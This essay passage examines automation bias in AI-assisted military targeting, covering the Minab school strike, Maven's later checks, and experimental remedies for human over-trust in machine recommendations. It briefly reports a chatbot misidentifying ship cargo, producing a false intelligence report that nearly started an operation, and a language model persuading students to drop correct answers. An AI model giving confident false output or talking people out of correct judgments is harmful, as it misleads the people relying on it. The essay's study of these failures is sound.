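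These changes address the failure in Minab more directly than slower approvals alone would. Analysts given an extra hour with the same wrong entry might still have missed the school, but an automatic search of the address could have found it. The new checks could encourage analysts to assume that unflagged targets are safe, but they could still reduce errors overall. Suppose 20 buildings on a target list have become civilian sites, and analysts working alone find ten of them. If software flags 16 and analysts reject all of those, only four are missed even if the analysts stop searching for themselves. If they keep searching and find half of the remaining four, two are missed. The software would make things worse only if it found fewer than ten and the analysts stopped searching. Central Command does not appear to have published how many such sites the new checks find.

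Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. A flag in Maven could therefore go unnoticed, as the analyst's 2019 note did, if another unit works from the database alone. Planners are more likely to notice a flag, because they use Maven to build target lists. But commanders bypassed warnings in the old databases too, so a flag offers no protection unless someone has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead.

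Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster. He said militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them. The changes to Maven, made after the strike, partly address that complaint.

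Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control over decisions that AI supports. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made a similar argument to O'Connor. He said that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that a single design flaw can have outsized effects because machines now do so much of the work of combining that intelligence. The Minab strike fits his first point if Bloomberg's sources are right that the review was compressed. It fits the second less well, because the known flaw was in a database far older than Maven.

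### The report about a Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN reported another error, which officials had caught in time (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning to act on it. An analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified the material.

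Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation and called it off. CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, quoted one as saying that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The analyst probably made a commission error by passing on the chatbot's answer, but this would count as automation bias only if the analyst could have checked the answer against other evidence. The officers who then prepared to board the ship had an intelligence report from a colleague, and if it did not disclose the chatbot's part, they had no reason to apply any doubts they had about AI. Senior Israeli commanders faced the same difficulty when reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm.

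The public accounts do not explain what led officials to re-examine the cargo, so it is hard to credit any particular safeguard. One plausible reason is that a plan to stop a Chinese ship, which could start a crisis with a nuclear power, would draw more scrutiny than one building on a list of 1,000. The cargo error would also have been easier to learn from, because a boarding party would have seen the real cargo within hours, whereas an air strike can destroy much of the evidence that it hit the wrong place. CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

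## Training, display design and procedures meant to reduce over-trust

Central Command changed Maven after the Minab strike, but it does not appear to have published a test of the changes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested several other remedies for over-trust, mostly on students in simulators. A remedy makes people more discerning if it raises the share of wrong recommendations they reject (*d*) by more than it raises the share of right ones they reject (*f*). Many of the experiments measured only how often people missed the machine's mistakes, so a drop in missed mistakes could reflect either better judgement or a general reluctance to follow the machine.

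### Warnings and practice with failures

The easiest measure is to tell people about automation bias. Skitka tried this with the 144 students who worked alone or in pairs in her flight simulator. She gave them one of three sets of instructions about checking the computer's directives.

| Instructions | Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the computer's directives | 3.84 (64%) |
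| You must check them | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check them, and here is how automation bias causes errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Ordering students to check had no clear effect on its own. Also explaining the bias to them cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but did not reduce omission errors, in which nothing on the screen prompts a person to look.

Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, which had no effect. A prompt that appears every time doesn't show which directive to doubt. Carmakers have had similar trouble with reminders. Kahn and colleagues describe a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly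 failed to pay attention. Four months later the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

People may learn more from experiencing an aid's failures first-hand than from being warned about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it then missed two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

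| | Warned only | Warned and saw failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The two groups performed almost equally at the second miss, probably because the first miss had taught the warned group the same lesson. In targeting, the first miss might involve a school, so learning the lesson in training would be much better. The groups were tiny (the first-miss percentages correspond to about eight people out of ten and two out of 11), but chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

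Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject a false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked no harder for problems when the aid was silent. An analyst who practises on bakeries labelled as ammunition depots may therefore get no better at finding unmarked clinics, and would need exercises on both.

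No experiment described here retested people weeks or months later. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that a failure affects people's behaviour more strongly than a run of successes. This suggests that the lesson might last through some shifts without a failure, but it doesn't show how many. Experience on the job may also help. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied 60 command-and-control teams, each with one person and two software agents. Experienced operators accepted fewer inappropriate recommendations, but the researchers could not assign experience, so those operators may have differed in other ways.

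### Telling people how reliable the machine is

Users can be told how often an aid fails, not just that it can fail. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of this information in *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), using a simulated infantry task with an aid that signalled either "friend" or "unknown". Participants who were told how reliable the "unknown" signal was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves.

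Suppose a soldier glimpses someone whose outline is twice as common among friends as among enemies. If 80% of the people the aid marks "unknown" are enemies, the glimpse lowers the chance that this person is an enemy from 80% to 67%. If only half are enemies, the chance falls from 50% to 33%. A soldier who does not know the aid's reliability cannot tell these situations apart. The reliability estimate must also fit current conditions, unlike the 90% accuracy estimate for Lavender, which officers remembered after the army had lowered the threshold.

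*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian defence research on displays that show how reliable an identification aid is. People's sensitivity improved when a graphic visibly degraded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification than when it showed the two separately. An increase in sensitivity is better evidence than a fall in one type of error, because people cannot achieve it just by shooting less often.

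Explaining why a machine fails can lead people to rely on it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues, students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from a computer. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation apparently made the errors seem excusable. Training therefore risks algorithm aversion if it shows people failures and over-trust if it explains them away. A course could test for both by including cases in which the machine is right and the trainee's first impression is wrong.

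### Making people answer for their accuracy

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to have to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Few other measures have reduced both kinds of error. Making students accountable for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit. A unit that judges its analysts by the number of targets they produce, as staff in Israel's target-production centre believed theirs did, holds them accountable for output when it should hold them accountable for accuracy.

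*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit from accountability in simulated combat identification. The 52 students in the study made more identification errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, making some airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, whichever group they were in. Airline pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The pilots who felt more accountable may also have been more careful to begin with. Military officers could resemble the pilots more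 than the students.

Accountability slows decisions, because checking a recommendation takes longer than simply approving it. It could also lead staff to reject more valid targets if a force punishes them for approving a wrong target but ignores the consequences of refusing a valid one. Requiring staff to justify every refusal but no approval encourages rubber-stamping.

A colleague who shares responsibility does not necessarily provide a useful check. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but the experiment was a harsh test of teamwork because the co-pilots were also given 75 multiplication problems to work through. She reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews, though that companion study had no pilots working alone for comparison. These results are a reason to doubt that a busy second person watching the same display is a useful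 check, but they are little evidence about someone who examines the target separately.

### Showing facts instead of recommending actions

A display can report a target's status, such as its identity or speed, or recommend what to do about it. Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a 1990 air-defence experiment, *Status or Recommendation*. Both helped when the computer was right, but people given a recommendation did worse than those given only status information when it was wrong.

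In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 professional pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the wings or the tail. The two kinds of icing require different responses, and the wrong one can make matters worse. One group had a display that showed where the ice was, another had a display that showed what to do, and a third had no aid. Pilots handled the icing better when either display gave correct information. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if it came as a command.

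The likely explanation, which Rovira and colleagues' targeting task suggested, is that a pilot who still has to choose a response may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies. Choosing a response takes time, so the choice of display is hardest in missile defence, where an operator may have only seconds.

Status displays protect less against over-trust when the status largely determines the action. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, not an order to fire, and the target database in the Minab case listed the school as a military facility. In both cases the action followed almost directly from the label. A display could give more protection by showing the basis for the label, such as "flight path matches; no IFF reply" or "last photograph reviewed seven years ago", so that the reviewer has something specific to question.

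Manzey and colleagues' experiments also limit the case for status displays. They compared aids that took over different amounts of the work, and people made errors from over-trust with every aid, so leaving the decision to the operator does not ensure that the operator checks the facts.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another design hides the machine's answer until the person has given their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs, one that made people wait for the recommendation and one that made them ask for it. People followed wrong AI recommendations less often with these designs than when a recommendation and explanation appeared immediately. They also liked the more protective designs less, and soldiers may find ways around a procedure they resent.

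Deciding before seeing the machine's answer does not stop people from changing their minds. The pathologists who abandoned correct estimates in favor of the AI's had already written down their own, and Holbrook's students had decided before the robot contradicted them. The design might work better if cases of disagreement went to another person, so that the first reviewer did not have an easy chance to switch.

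Requiring reviewers to describe a compound before they see the software's labels also makes them look at all of it, so this may be one of the few designs that helps against omission errors. It also leaves a record of their initial judgments, from which a force could calculate how often seeing the labels led reviewers to fix a mistake and how often it led them to make one.

The drawback is that somebody must do the whole assessment by hand, which gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save. A force could limit manual assessment to a random sample or to targets near homes. For some nominations manual assessment is impossible, because nobody can look at the phone records of two million people and form an independent view of whether one of them is a militant.

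### Mixed results from explanations

Reviewers who cannot repeat the machine's work might still examine its reasons, but Ziadeh and Knoche found mixed evidence on whether this helps. In some studies, people thought longer and felt better informed when the software showed evidence against its own recommendation, but in others this only added to their mental workload. Results are also mixed for "model cards", which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. One study found less automation bias, while others found no effect.

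Some of the disagreement may come from differences between users. Ziadeh and Knoche report that subject experts value knowing how the model works overall but rely less on explanations of a single recommendation, because they can judge the raw data themselves. People who can adjust a system may also trust it too much because they think its output reflects their own knowledge.

A justification can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer, as when Jones and colleagues' language model persuaded students to abandon correct ones. An explanation that lists the sources and dates behind a target nomination at least gives an analyst something to check.

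### A second check from a different source

Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, and 40 of them can't be identified as wrong from the file. A reviewer who catches 70% of the other 60 lets 58 wrong recommendations through. If a second reviewer with the same skill reads the same file and makes unrelated mistakes, 45 still get through. If the second reviewer instead uses a different source, such as new photographs or business listings, and catches only half of what the first missed, 29 get through. The less skilled reviewer is more useful here because the new source can reveal errors that the file can't.

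As in the Maven example, the second check takes staff time and loses valid targets if either reviewer can veto an attack. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover some of those targets but add more delay. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, which could influence them as much as the machine's label does.

### Planting false targets

A force can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the files they review. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A targeting unit could plant false information, such as a label identifying a bakery as an ammunition depot, and could also remove true information, such as the marking for a clinic next to a real depot.

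To estimate a detection rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a unit would need

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

planted errors. At five minutes each, 81 reviews would take less than seven hours of staff time. Measuring how often reviewers reject valid targets would require a similar sample of confirmed ones.

Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert. In a 2005 laboratory simulation of baggage screening by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Later work from the same laboratory found that much of this change came from people being less willing to report a target, not less able to see one. If targeting works similarly, planted errors would make reviewers catch more real mistakes but also reject more valid targets.

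The unit would have to block any attack on the planted targets and make the planted errors look like real ones. If staff learn to recognise the planted errors, the measured detection rate will be higher than the rate for real errors, and the unit will trust its reviewers more than it should.

### Minimum review times

In theory, a minimum review time would prevent twenty-second approvals. With a five-minute minimum, one reviewer could handle no more than 12 targets an hour, so the officer who could sign off on 80 an hour with Maven would need six colleagues to maintain that rate. Some valid targets would move away during the wait, though the rule itself would not reject any. Forces could apply the rule to buildings, where a few minutes rarely matter, and exempt incoming missiles and mobile launchers.

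There is little reason to expect a minimum review time to be enough by itself. The pathologists made harmful switches as often without time pressure as with it, and a reviewer can spend the required five minutes on something else. A rule requiring the reviewer to open a recent photograph and record something visible in it would be harder to satisfy without looking, though Skitka's result suggests that an order to check may have little effect if nobody enforces it.

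### Making refusal worthwhile

A reviewer who notices an error may still have reason to stay quiet. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that people lose the ability to detect errors when questioning the system causes them more trouble than independent checking seems worth.

A simple model shows how strong this pressure can be. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Refusing a valid target costs the reviewer *R*, perhaps a reprimand. Approving a wrong one costs *A*, but only if somebody discovers the mistake and traces it to the reviewer, which happens with probability *t*. A reviewer who considers only these personal costs will refuse when

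*q* > *R* / (*R* + *tA*).

If *A* is ten times *R* and superiors discover every mistaken approval, the reviewer will refuse at 9% doubt. If they discover only one in 20, the reviewer will approve unless the doubt exceeds 67%. If superiors also count every refusal against the reviewer because nobody investigates whether it was right, then with the same numbers the reviewer would expect a smaller penalty for approving, even when certain that the target was a school. Most people would refuse anyway, but they might not look hard for evidence that would make them refuse.

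A force could change these incentives by investigating a sample of refusals and crediting reviewers for the justified ones. It should not reward the number of refusals, since a reviewer could earn that reward by refusing targets at random. The investigations would take intelligence staff away from finding new targets, and reviewers would probably reject more valid targets at first, while they learned what counts as a good reason to refuse. None of the experiments described here tested such a reward.

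### What governments require

Three official texts address over-trust, with different scope and legal force.

| Text | What it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Military AI in general | Train people who use or approve it to understand its limits and reduce automation bias | Not legally binding; nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024 |
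| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Train operators and commanders in the system's limits; provide an interface that trained operators readily understand | Pentagon policy; the White House ordered a revision in 2026 |
| UN experts' text, May 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | "Detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Provisional negotiating text |

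Kahn and colleagues quote the declaration and the UN text as evidence that governments treat automation bias as a practical safety problem. The UN wording is stricter in one respect, because a state cannot detect automation bias without measuring how its operators behave. A state could claim to meet the declaration's standard by giving a lecture, even though warnings did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment.

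Of the three texts, the declaration most clearly covers software such as Lavender or Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. The other two are about weapons, so a government could argue that they do not apply to a separate targeting platform. The declaration therefore contains the clearest commitment on automation bias for such software, but no court can enforce it.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, reports after each operation on where the AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Mandatory verification would add little if it only meant another click on the same screen, but the reports and boards could supply the feedback that targeting analysts usually lack.

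### What armed forces have tested

Armed forces teach soldiers about the limits of automation, but there is little public evidence that they test whether the teaching works. West Point gives all its cadets some instruction in working with AI, but Kahn and colleagues did not test them before and after the lessons. The researchers write that states are still working out which methods work best. The US Army came closer to a proper test after the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley's team reported good results from a course of difficult practice cases, but the Army did little to adopt the method.

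*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes more realistic trials with live fire, in which 12 American military police soldiers wore goggles that limited their vision and used an identification aid of varying reliability. Similar trials could compare soldiers who had experienced the aid's failures in training to soldiers who had only heard about them, and repeat the comparison six months later.

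After studying the Tesla crashes, Kahn and colleagues recommended qualification standards for how well users understand an automated system. A military standard could require each reviewer to catch a set share of planted errors without rejecting too many valid targets. Reviewers would have to requalify whenever the software changed, because a new version may make different mistakes.
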